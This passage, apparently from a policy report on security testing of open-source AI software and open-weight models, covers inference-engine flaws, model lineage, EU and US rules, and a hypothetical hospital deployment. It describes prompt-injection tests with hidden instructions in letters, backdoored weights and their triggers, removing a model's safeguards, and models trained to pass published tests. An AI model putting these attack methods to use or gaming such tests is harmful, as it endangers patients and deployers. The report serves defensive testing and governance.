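Version 0.5.6 of LMCache fixes the flaw, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). It replaces pickle with a format that accepts only approved types of data, drops the administrator rights and corrects the example. OffSeq's account is dated 16 October, so attackers had at most nine days between JFrog's disclosure and the fix, but operators may have taken much longer to install it. Version 0.5.6 also changes the message format, so machines running the old version probably cannot exchange messages with updated ones. An operator with a large system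 might have to update everything at once.

Updating LMCache also leaves the operator's own settings alone, so a server set up from the old example will keep listening on every network interface. This is less dangerous now that the server no longer uses pickle. But the day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed reports alleging that outsiders could read other customers' cached data without logging in. The maintainers had not confirmed the reports, but if they are true, the old setting still puts that data at risk.

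### Bills of materials, signatures and lineage

One record that could help a warning reach the right people is a bill of materials, which lists a product's components. If the letter-writing firm gives one to the clinics, they can search it for Quillserve on the day of the advisory. But the list normally names whole packages, not individual files. The file that SGLang took from vLLM would count as part of SGLang, so a search for vLLM would miss it. To find copied code, someone has to compare the files.

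Signatures confirm where a file came from, but only for the exact file that was signed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has released a common method for signing models, Model Signing v1.0, described in its *AI/ML Security Working Group*. Compression alters the file, so Plover's signature will not match Ida's version. She can sign her own version, but that would prove only that it came from her, not that she started from Plover. A signature also remains valid after someone discovers a backdoor, unless people can find out that the publisher has withdrawn the file.

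A lineage record fills that gap by naming the model's parent. If Ida and Tomas had both filled one in, the hub could have followed the links from Plover and warned everyone who visited either page. The record does not show whether a backdoor survived Tomas's training, and a dishonest or careless uploader can leave the parent out. Testers can sometimes identify an undeclared parent by comparing weights, since a small amount of further training changes them only slightly. Compression and merging make this harder.

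There are few good figures on how many publishers use these records, and the G7's guidelines on bills of materials for AI date only from 2026. The available evidence suggests that many publishers record very little. Lazarine and colleagues found that publishers named the training datasets for 5% of models and the software library used to develop them for 56%. Those figures are nearly three years old and do not cover parent models, which hubs may now record better. In Liu and colleagues' study, 33 of 52 language-model repositories listed the versions of the packages they needed, which is about the minimum for a bill of materials.

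Another kind of proof, called attestation, shows what code a server is running at a given moment. As *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains, special hardware signs a certificate identifying that code, and the customer checks it against the published fingerprint before sending a prompt. If the firm ran its model on a rented server, attestation could confirm that the server had the corrected version of Quillserve. It cannot show that the corrected version has no other flaws, and few people use it so far. Miller estimates that providers with this kind of hardware handle at most 0.5% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to AI providers.

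### Testing the system with a recall drill

Researchers could run a practice recall of a model, as food companies do to check that they can trace a bad batch. They would publish a harmless base model and ask volunteers to make perhaps 200 derivatives by compressing it, training it further and merging it with other models, then upload them as people ordinarily do. Only the researchers would have the full record of which models came from which. They would then announce a pretend defect and ask other teams to find every derivative, first using only the hub's records and then also comparing weights. The share of derivatives found, and the number of unrelated models wrongly included, would show how well lineage tracking works and which kinds of change make it fail.

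For engines, researchers can use real fixes as the test. After a release like LMCache 0.5.6, they could scan for exposed servers every week and record the version wherever a server reports it. Exposed servers are probably worse maintained than most, so vendors would need to supply figures for customers behind firewalls.

A vendor could test whether the records change what people do by giving a bill of materials to half its customers, chosen at random, and checking whether they install the next security fix sooner than the rest. If both halves took equally long, the delay would probably come from the work of updating, and better records would not shorten it.

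## Who is responsible for the testing

Four parties could test open-source AI software for security flaws: the maintainers of a program, the developer of a model, the hub that distributes the files, and the deployer that runs them.

### What the four parties can do

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can afford | Why it may decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | The code and the reports they receive | The code, for everyone who updates | Often only spare time | They give the software away and promise nothing |
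| Model developers | The training data and method | The next version, but not copies already downloaded | Extensive tests at large companies, few elsewhere | They cannot control what others do with the weights |
| Hubs | Every upload | What they list, label or remove | Automatic scans, but close study of very few files | The files belong to other people |
| Deployers | Their own settings, data and connections | Their own installation | Anything from a security team to nothing | They assume that somebody else has tested it |

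The people who know how the software is used can seldom change it. In the case of CVE-2025-47277, only administrators knew whether their machines had a second network connection, but they had to rely on vLLM's developers to correct the code.

Resources also vary widely within each group. Google's engineers work on TensorFlow, while volunteers maintain llama.cpp. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Open Source Security* (2024), a report by outside advisers to the agency, calls it unreasonable to expect an unpaid volunteer to drop everything for an urgent fix. Open-source licences supply software "as is", so people who install it become responsible for its security, often without realising it.

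Hubs can see more models than anyone else, but they host far too many to test each one under modification. If testing one model this way cost $50, testing the four million model versions that Protect AI had scanned on Hugging Face would cost $200 million.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

For software sold in the EU, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) largely determines who is responsible for testing. It applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who supply a product under their own name as a commercial activity. Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, and their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

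A volunteer who publishes a program without making money from it has no duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, even if companies fund the work or contribute code. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says that donations rarely change this and may cover a developer's reasonable living expenses. But a developer who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price, and so becomes a manufacturer under the Act.

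Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use are called stewards. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* names the Apache Software Foundation as a very probable example. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the Act does not require them to run any tests. Under the draft guidance, their reporting duties depend on what they do:

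- A foundation that only manages a project's brand and donations has nothing to report.
- One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents affecting them.
- One that provides developers must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

The European Commission notes that stewards do not face administrative fines. Guides give different dates for when stewards must start reporting. *Art. 24 CRA*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, dates all stewards' duties from December 2027, while other guides date the reporting duty from September 2026. The minimum support an organisation must give to count as a steward is also unclear, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

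Hosting software on an open repository does not in itself create duties. A repository host would count as a distributor only if it supplied the software commercially, and it would then have to check that products carried the EU's conformity mark.

A company that builds open-source parts into a product is the manufacturer of that product and must make sure the parts do not compromise the product's security. The Act suggests checking whether a part gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, or running additional tests, depending on the risk. If the company finds a flaw in a part, it must tell the maintainers, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written.

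Manufacturers must also test their products regularly throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, explains that manufacturers must review whether new threats require new tests and cannot just repeat the same ones.

The reporting duty covers any flaw in a manufacturer's product that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send an early warning, and 72 hours to follow it with a more detailed notification. Once a fix or workaround is available, it has two weeks to submit its final report. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty extends to products on the market before December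 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so companies have to keep their own evidence that they met the deadline (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). Because early reporting means more people know about a flaw before a fix exists, the response team may, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing the report to other countries.

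A developer who publishes only model weights may have no duties under the Act, because it defines software as computer code. The draft guidance describes code as either instructions that a processor runs directly or text in a programming language, and weights are neither. A company that sells a product containing those weights still has to assess the risks of the whole product.

### The AI Act's exemption for open models

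The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

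Developers of these models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts them from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They do not have to publish the training code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

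The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains.

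A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much text, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack, whether or not the weights are public. It does not require adversarial testing for less capable models, so the exemption only saves their developers some paperwork.

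### Rules in the United States

Most US federal guidance on the subject is voluntary. This includes CISA's principles for package repositories, the G7 guidelines on bills of materials and the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. CISA's July 2026 guide makes recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind the projects whose software they use. Agencies can make security a condition of purchase, and the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee notes that procurement rules generally place liability on the vendor. But these measures put no pressure on companies that don't sell to the government.

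Three states have passed laws on developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed once others can use, modify or copy it, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. However, its rules on securing weights apply only to weights that have not been released.

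New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Published summaries of the two laws mention no separate rules for open weights.

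None of the three laws would require anyone to look for ordinary flaws in an inference engine. Volunteer projects fall far below the thresholds, and so would someone like Tomas, who trained a copy of Plover on veterinary notes.

### A volunteer-run engine in a company's product

Suppose the firm that sells letter-writing software to veterinary clinics has customers in the EU. Its product runs on the clinics' own servers and contains Quillserve. Volunteers maintain Quillserve and publish it for free. They accept donations, and no foundation supports them.

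Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the volunteers do not have to test, report or fix anything. From December 2027, the firm must test its product, including the way it uses Quillserve. If the volunteers close a report without a fix, as llama.cpp's maintainers did, the firm must still deal with the flaw for as long as it supports the product. It could write a patch and share it with the volunteers, switch off adapter uploads or use a different engine.

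The firm already has to report attacks. If a clinic discovers a break-in through Quillserve, the firm's 24 hours to report it begin when the firm becomes aware of it. The volunteers may hear of an attack first, but they do not have to report it and may not know that the firm exists. The Act does not require the clinics to install the fix, but data-protection law may.

The answer could change if the firm ran the product on its own servers and the clinics used it through a web browser. According to Orrick, software that users only access remotely regularly falls outside the Act. Other EU rules cover cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies, so a small firm might not be covered by either. If the maintainers formed a company and sold a supported version of Quillserve, that company would be the manufacturer of the paid version and probably the steward of the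 free one.

The rules leave Plover largely untested. A model that Ida can compress to fit on an office computer probably took far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations to train, so its publisher would not have to test it adversarially. The firm would have to consider the model when assessing its product, but it has no access to the training data and little chance of finding a backdoor.

### Duties on commercial users or on publishers

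The Cyber Resilience Act places most of the burden on companies that use open-source software commercially. These companies earn money from the software, know what their products do and can contact their customers. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee appeals to the liability law principle that the cost of harm should fall on whoever can best prevent it. Volunteers are poorly placed to bear that cost, even if they know the code well. If publishing free code brought legal duties, some would presumably stop publishing it.

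One drawback is that companies duplicate each other's work. If 500 companies each spent 40 hours testing Quillserve, they would spend 20,000 hours between them, much of it on the same checks. A single 1,000-hour audit could go deeper in a twentieth of the total time. The companies might also send the maintainers hundreds of reports about the same few flaws.

Another drawback is that many people run software nobody sold them. The owners of the exposed Ollama servers that Rapid7 found had probably downloaded the program themselves. No manufacturer has a duty to test their installations or warn them about attacks.

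Requiring publishers to test their work makes more sense for models than for programs. A model's developer has the training data, can test the model before anyone else has a copy, and can delay the release if the results are bad. Companies that train large models can also usually afford the tests.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, objects that many rules assume developers control the model, though they lose that control when they publish its weights. Broad liability for misuse would therefore favour closed models. This is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for everything people do with their weights, but a much weaker objection to requiring tests before release, such as those OpenAI ran for gpt-oss.

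Who should test therefore seems to depend on the layer. Companies that sell products containing engines or gateways should test those components, if the companies can share the work. Developers with the money to test should have the first responsibility for weights. The two EU laws roughly follow this division, but they do little about people like Ida and Tomas, who change a model between its release and its use. De Gregorio warns that a threshold based on computing power can miss an efficient but dangerous model, though the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

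### Who pays

A duty on companies does not by itself give maintainers any money, because a company could meet it by testing its own product and sending the maintainers more reports to deal with.

One solution is to pay the maintainers. The company Tidelift pays them to follow secure development practices and checks that they do. If sorting a project's security reports cost €50,000 a year, 500 companies could cover it for €100 each. Getting them to pay is difficult because a company benefits from the work even if it contributes nothing.

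Funders can also pay for audits, as Alpha-Omega did for 25 AI projects. An audit is easier to fund because it has a fixed price and an end date, but the maintainers then have to fix what it finds. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee wrote, "The problem is not finding software bugs but fixing them." An audit budget should therefore include money for repairs.

The committee's preferred solution is a curator, its term for an organisation paid to take responsibility for open-source packages. Red Hat does this for Linux, and by 2024 Google was offering secured versions of more than 2,500 Java and Python packages. Curators also fix older versions, which volunteers often no longer support. The committee found that most open-source software had no curator.

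Larger organisations could also run tests for smaller projects. The committee proposes standard templates that describe how to build and test a program, so that others can run the fuzzer and pay for the computing. This would suit AI projects whose tests need expensive graphics processors.

The Cyber Resilience Act could reduce both the cost and the duplication of testing. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing the security of open-source software, which manufacturers, users or public bodies could pay for. If companies could rely on a shared assessment of Quillserve, they would spend less than if each tested it separately.

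### Evidence that would favour one allocation

Researchers could compare AI programs that many EU products contain with similar ones that few do, from before the Act's start date in December 2027 until some years after. They would record how many valid reports each project received, the share it fixed within 90 days and how many patches companies contributed. If patches and fix rates rose mainly in the first group, that would support placing duties on commercial users. If only the number of reports rose, the Act would mostly have added to the maintainers' work.

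ENISA must report on trends in the notifications every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. In these reports, ENISA could separate exploited flaws that already had a fix from those that did not. This would help show whether companies should update faster or projects need more help.

A smaller experiment could show how much of the testing work companies can share. Ten companies would test the same engine separately, each in its own product, and compare results. If they found mostly the same flaws, a jointly funded test would be a better use of their money. If most flaws depended on how a company had set up the engine, each company would need to test its own product.

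Researchers could collect weaknesses found in models after release and check whether each was already present in the published weights. They would then give a separate team the original model and a fixed budget to see how many of those weaknesses it could find. The more the team found, the stronger the case would be for requiring developers to test before release. If most of the weaknesses had appeared only after somebody changed the model, the duty to test would belong to whoever made the change or deployed the changed model.

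## What guidance on testing could contain

A company with a legal duty to test its product still has to decide which tests to run and what to do with the results. Several organisations have published advice on this, but much of it suits models that the developer can still change, monitor or switch off.

### Existing guidance

The most formal document is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a voluntary standard from ETSI, a European standards body. It builds on the UK Government's code of practice and guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

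ETSI requires developers to assess every model's security before release, publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, and release hashes of the model's components. Deployers must test a system before using it and repeat evaluations of any released model they plan to use. ETSI recommends that both groups hire independent testers.

These requirements also cover open-source models, but ETSI adds that some are "less applicable" to them, without identifying which. It refers readers to another clause for the provisions on open source, but that clause contains none. Deployers are supposed to test with the developer's support, but developers who publish weights seldom know who runs them. Developers also need contingency plans for when they cannot provide updates. They normally cannot update weights that others have downloaded, but ETSI does not explain what such a plan should contain.

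The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has the same caveat about open-source models and refers developers to a separate guide, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The guide includes the example of a small organisation that releases a language model for legal work. The organisation does light red teaming, invites outside experts to help and publishes a summary of the findings with the model. This is realistic advice for a small team. But the guide treats misuse of models as out of scope, and none of its testing examples involves a copy whose safeguards someone has removed.

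*AI security testing*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives more detailed procedures. It tells testers to collect known attacks, adapt them to the system, run them repeatedly and test again after any fix. Two of its instructions need changing for open weights. Testers are told to send prompt attacks through the filters that real users face, but a person who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. They may also skip attacks calculated from the weights if attackers are unlikely to obtain the weights, but this exception doesn't apply once the weights are public.

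OWASP (2025) also published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide, which divides tests among the application, model, infrastructure and data. The guide's repository lists 32 tests. Two cover model theft, which hardly matters once the developer has published the model. None of the test titles refers to testing a model after someone has removed its safeguards.

Two other documents are for people who publish open-source work. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises model publishers to use safe file formats, sign their releases and publish measurements of weaknesses such as prompt injection. It doesn't include tests of modified copies. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a handbook from OpenSSF and CNCF, concentrates on how software projects can handle reports and use AI tools to find flaws.

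US guidance is unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency has since renamed the project, with "SI" standing for super intelligence, and is reviewing comments on the draft. NIST also offers a testing platform, Dioptra, and secure development practices for generative AI.

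### Scope and threat model

Guidance for open-source AI could start with the threat model that Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend. In it, maintainers answer four questions: what they are building, how someone could break it, what they will do about that, and how well they did. They also list configurations that they forbid or don't consider a concern, which gives them grounds to reject reports about those configurations.

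Past disputes suggest that an AI project should also state whether it supports the use of files, models and network messages from untrusted sources. TensorFlow's developers do this for models, but vLLM's users could easily miss that they had to provide a safe network.

For published weights, the threat model should assume that the attacker can practise attacks in private, train the model further and extract secrets from it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that a model's knowledge is spread across its weights, whereas an ordinary program keeps sensitive information in specific places. A developer therefore cannot lock one part of a published model and has to keep secrets out of the training data.

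### Which projects to test first

Nobody can test everything thoroughly. The evidence suggests giving priority to programs that accept input from strangers, store passwords or have access to other systems. LiteLLM does all three. A project whose code others have copied also deserves early testing, since one mistake may have spread to several programs.

The quick attack on LMDeploy suggests that popularity should count for less than it usually does when deciding which projects to test first. A lack of CVEs should not lower a project's priority either, because it may only mean that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities.

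Short audits like the one by Ada Logics are a sensible way to start. A funder with 1,000 hours could spend four hours reviewing each of 150 projects, then 40 hours on each of the ten that looked worst. It would also need to set aside money for fixes.

### Tests for each layer

Most of the tests in this table come from guidance by ETSI, OWASP, Google or Sotiropoulos. Those marked "inferred" are based on past failures and research into modified models.

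| Layer | Test | Who runs it | When | What to do on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Compare recorded sources and dates with reports of poisoned data | Model developer | Before training and after each such report | Remove the data and retrain, or warn users |
| Weights as published | Run known and new prompt attacks many times | Developer, then outside testers | Before release and when new attacks appear | Retrain before release; afterwards, publish the success rate and advise deployers to limit access |
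| Weights after modification (inferred) | Remove the safeguards from a copy and measure what it can do | Developers of highly capable models | Before release | Delay publication or keep the weights private |
| Derivative model | Repeat the parent model's tests | Whoever changed the model | Before uploading it | Correct it, or describe the weakness on its page |
| Model file | Check the format, hash and signature, and scan for hidden code | Hub and deployer | At upload and download | Block the file or refuse to load it |
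| Loader and inference engine (inferred) | Fuzz the code that reads files and requests | Project, with donated computing | Continuously | Fix the flaw and publish an advisory |
| Configuration | Try to connect from the wrong network, without a login and with default keys | Deployer | Before use and after each update | Keep the system offline until it refuses the connection |
| Tools and documents | Send forbidden requests to the access controls and hide instructions in documents | Deployer | Before use and when tools or prompts change | Remove the tool or reduce its access |
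| Model hub (inferred) | Send a practice warning to makers of derivative models | Hub | Once a year | Correct missing links and contact details |

Test reports should give the versions of both the test and the software. OWASP's *AISVS*, a catalogue of AI security requirements, is a good model. OWASP does not change a stable version after releasing it, so a claim to have met version 1.0 always refers to the same requirements.

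### Before a release that nobody can reverse

Nobody can recall published weights, so testing them before release should take more time and have stricter conditions for stopping than testing a program. ETSI sets the same requirements for both. The additional steps proposed here are inferred from how OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot handled their releases.

Under such guidance, the developer would decide before testing which results would stop publication, and write them down. If it decided after seeing the results, it would be tempted to choose a limit that the model already met. It would then test modified copies of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and let outsiders test a hosted version.

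Outside testers need to finish early enough to affect the decision. Moonshot's four days for Kimi K3 were probably too few. A minimum of two weeks after the last outside report would be more useful, though the right length is a matter of judgement and depends on how long retraining takes.

A developer could still set loose conditions or ignore them under commercial pressure. An outside body should therefore review the conditions for the most capable models before testing starts. A model much weaker than those already public would need only the file checks and a short set of behaviour tests.

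### Retesting after changes

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again. In announcing a method for continuous assessment, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. But developers may disagree about what makes an update "major". It would be clearer to choose the tests by what has changed:

- After any change to the weights, including compression, repeat the behaviour tests.
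- After an engine update, repeat the configuration tests and a short set of behaviour tests, because the new version may prepare prompts differently.
- After adding a tool, prompt or source of documents, repeat the tests for hidden instructions and access rights.
- When somebody publishes a new attack, try it even if nothing in the system has changed.

The short set could be quick enough for a deployer to run before every update. If each attempt takes ten seconds, 300 attempts take 50 minutes.

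### Private reports and warnings about derivatives

Google advises model publishers to explain what they count as a vulnerability and how to report one privately. For software, Aniszczyk and colleagues want people who report a flaw to include a demonstration of the attack, a proposed patch where possible, and test cases that will reveal the flaw if it returns.

Maintainers should also give a reason when they close a report without a fix, so that people who run a program like llama.cpp can judge whether they need to protect themselves.

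Makers of derivative models need a different kind of notice. Sotiropoulos recommends publicly announcing model updates in the changelog and on a mailing list at least a month in advance. That gives users time to prepare for an ordinary update but is much too slow for a security fix. A security warning should go out as soon as recipients can do something useful about the problem. It should include the hash of the faulty weights, a way to check whether a derivative has the same defect, and advice for people who cannot replace their copy.

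The hub should send the warning directly to the makers of all known descendants of the faulty model, and deployers should be able to subscribe to warnings about any ancestor of the model they use.

### Measures of success

The number of flaws found is a poor measure, because it can rise when testing improves or when the code gets worse. OWASP recommends stating in advance how much of a system the tests should cover, and reporting any untested area as a finding.

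Another method is to plant known flaws in a private copy of a program and see how many the testers find. Suppose they find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the program probably has about 15 real flaws (12 ÷ 0.8), so the testers have missed about three. The estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find. Researchers could test methods of detecting backdoors in the same way, using models in which they have planted backdoors.

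For deployers, the most useful measure is the time from a public warning until their server is safe, whether they install a fix or switch off the faulty feature. For volunteer projects, someone should also record how much time following the guidance takes. If a project's security work rose from five hours a month to 40 without producing more fixes, the guidance would have failed that project.

### Actions for each party

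These divisions follow from what each party can see and change.

- A government could pay for audits and repairs, run tests that need secret or dangerous material, and maintain a tested set of example configurations. It could also ask suppliers for their test results when it buys software.
- A software project would publish its threat model and reporting address, choose safe default settings and add a test for each flaw it fixes.
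- A hub would check files, show which checks it had run, record the parents of each model and pass on warnings.
- A deployer would keep an inventory, test its own configuration and tools, and decide in advance who may switch the system off.

### A hospital prepares to run a model

Suppose a hospital wants to use Plover, the invented open-weight model, to summarise referral letters and draft replies. It plans to run the model with vLLM on its own servers so that patient records never leave the hospital. Plover will have one tool for looking up the patient's record and another for saving a draft for a doctor to check. Sotiropoulos's example is also a hospital, but it reaches its model through an outside provider's service and has no engine or weights of its own to test.

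The hospital's staff start with an inventory. ETSI requires one that shows how the parts depend on each other, and NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* explains that a flaw in a single component could expose data or let an attacker run malicious code. The staff list the exact Plover file, vLLM and the packages it needs, the two tools, every network connection and the accounts with access. For each entry, they record who is responsible for it and where its maintainers publish security advisories.

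In doing so, they find that the supplier's script installed LMCache, the program that shares cached results between engines. The hospital has only one vLLM server and doesn't need LMCache, so they remove it and have one fewer program to update.

Next, a technician downloads Plover to a computer with no access to the hospital's network and checks the files. The weights are in safetensors format, which cannot run code, but the download also includes a Python script. The technician deletes the script because vLLM can run this type of model without it. The technician then compares the file's hash with the one on the publisher's own website, because an attacker who had taken over only the publisher's account on the hub could have changed both the file and the hash shown there.

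The hash matches and the signature is valid. The technician copies the file to the hospital's internal storage, and the server loads it only from there. A backdoor is still possible, and the publisher has not released the training data, so the hospital records a possible backdoor as an unresolved risk.

### The hospital tests its configuration and tools

The staff set up a test server with invented patient records and try to misuse it:

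- From an office computer, they try to contact vLLM directly. Only the hospital's gateway should be able to reach it.
- They try the gateway without a login, with its default key and with the account of someone who has left.
- From the vLLM server, they try to open an outside website and the main patient database. Both attempts should fail.
- They send an image and an audio file. The hospital uses only text, so the server should reject both.

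The last test follows from ETSI's requirement to manage the risks of functions a system doesn't need. vLLM has had a flaw in the code that decodes audio. Switching off audio and images protects the hospital from many similar flaws before anyone discovers them.

The staff then test the tools without the model. OWASP recommends sending forbidden requests directly to the access controls, because an instruction in a prompt cannot enforce a rule. While logged in to work on one patient's letter, a tester requests another patient's record from the lookup tool, and the tool returns it. Plover's instructions told it to look up only the patient named in the letter, but the tool did not enforce that restriction. The hospital changes the tool to accept only requests for the patient whose letter the doctor has opened, and the tester's next 50 attempts fail.

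They test the model's behaviour only at this point. Outside testers write 300 referral letters with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background. Because attackers can download Plover too, the testers use its weights to calculate some of the wording. The letters go through the hospital's real scanning system, since a hidden instruction that works when typed into a chat window may be lost in scanning.

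In this example, 12 of the 300 letters (4%) change the draft in a way the attacker wanted. The true rate for letters of this kind is probably between about 2% and 7%. None of the letters gives Plover access to another patient's record, because the lookup tool blocks it. The staff also run ordinary letters through the system to make sure the protections haven't made it useless.

### The decision to deploy

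A 4% success rate would be unacceptable if Plover could send letters or change prescriptions. Here the worst result is a misleading draft, which a doctor should notice when comparing it with the original letter. Doctors in a hurry may not check carefully, so the hospital shows the letter next to the draft and starts with one department.

A named manager approves the system in writing and records the 4% result, the possibility of a backdoor and the reasons for accepting both. ETSI requires this kind of justification for poorly documented components, along with a risk assessment and measures to limit harm. The manager also sets conditions for stopping use of the system, such as a draft that contains information about the wrong patient. If the hospital later wants Plover to send replies itself, that will require a new decision based on new tests.

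### A new CVE appears

Six weeks later in this hypothetical example, on a Friday afternoon, vLLM's maintainers announce a flaw in the code that decodes images. An attacker can use a crafted image to run commands on the server, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The administrator responsible for vLLM reads the advisory on the project's page, where it may appear days before it does in a public database.

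The inventory shows that the hospital runs an affected version with image input switched off. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot judge an organisation's risk, because they don't know how it has set up the software. The hospital's risk is probably much lower than the 9.8 score suggests. But a setting may not work as its name implies, as users of vLLM's faulty network option discovered. The administrator therefore sends a harmless image to the test server and confirms from the log that vLLM rejected it before decoding it.

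If the server had accepted the image, the administrator would have disconnected the system that evening, and the doctors would have written their own replies over the weekend. Waiting until Monday would have been dangerous, given how quickly an attacker tried to exploit LMDeploy's flaw.

On Monday, the staff install the new version on the test server and repeat the configuration tests and the test with the 300 letters. The letter results are similar, but the new installation has reverted to its default settings and accepts connections from the whole office network. The staff correct this before updating the main server. They also search the logs for image requests, starting from the date of the first public change to the faulty code. If they found any that vLLM had decoded, they would treat the server as compromised, replace its passwords and rebuild it from a clean copy.

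A warning about Plover's weights would be harder to deal with, because there might be no corrected version. The hospital would disconnect Plover and test another model with the same letters and tools. Because the tests would already be written, the hospital might replace Plover in days instead of months.

### How much test detail to publish

Other people need the details of a test to check it and protect themselves, but attackers can use the same details. Sotiropoulos suggests publishing a summary and giving fuller reports to customers who ask. This works for a company that knows its customers, but Plover's publisher would find it hard to tell whether a request came from a real hospital or from someone pretending to work at one.

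The case for publishing a software flaw is strong once a fix is out, because attackers can already work from the patch and the advisory. The project could still wait a few weeks before publishing a working attack or adding the finder's test case to its public code, to give deployers who are slow to update a little more time.

Delaying publication does much less to make the details of a model weakness safe, because old copies of the weights remain in use. A better test is who could act on the information. CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet helped deployers choose and check a model, and gave attackers little. A working recipe for turning an open model into a biological weapons adviser would help attackers and give deployers little. Developers should publish the first kind of detail and share the second only with trusted testers and authorities.

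A backdoor's trigger is a difficult case. Ida and Tomas need the trigger to find out whether their versions of Plover still react to it, but an attacker could use it against every copy that does. The hub could run the test for them without revealing the trigger. This would not help people who keep their models private, so the publisher would have to weigh their interests against the risk of new attacks. If attackers already knew the trigger, the publisher would have little reason to keep it secret.

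The public report could safely give the settings and results of every test, with a hash in place of any secret prompts. Anyone who received the prompts later could then confirm that the tester had not changed them after seeing the results, but not that the test was good.

Another reason to keep some prompts private is that a developer could train its next model on a published test, and the model might then pass without being any safer against slightly different attacks. Testers should therefore publish enough examples for others to understand the method, but keep some prompts unpublished and replace those regularly.

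### Demands that volunteers can meet

ETSI's definition of a developer includes any individual responsible for creating or adapting a model. Ida compressed Plover in her spare time, so she would count. To follow the standard, she would need a security assessment, a separate environment for adjusting models, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. The standard is voluntary, so she would probably ignore it, and nobody would get even the information she could easily have provided.

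It would be better to ask someone uploading a compressed model for the parent model's name and hash, the compression method, a contact address and the results of a short automatic test. A model hub could fill in some of this and run the test during the upload. The uploader might spend half an hour on it.

For a volunteer software project like Quillserve, the minimum could be a private way to report flaws, a short threat model, safe default settings and a public advisory for each serious flaw it fixes. Maintainers can set up the first two in an afternoon using the examples Aniszczyk and colleagues link to. Changing the defaults may take longer, but it protects people who install the program without reading the documentation.

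Deadlines are harder to justify, because many projects already struggle to sort the reports they receive. If the guidance required volunteers to assess every report within a week, some would stop accepting reports. Projects can reduce the load by requiring each report to include a demonstration that works on the real program. Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest that projects also consider requiring a proposed patch, but this could turn away people who can find a flaw but can't fix it, so patches should be welcome but optional.

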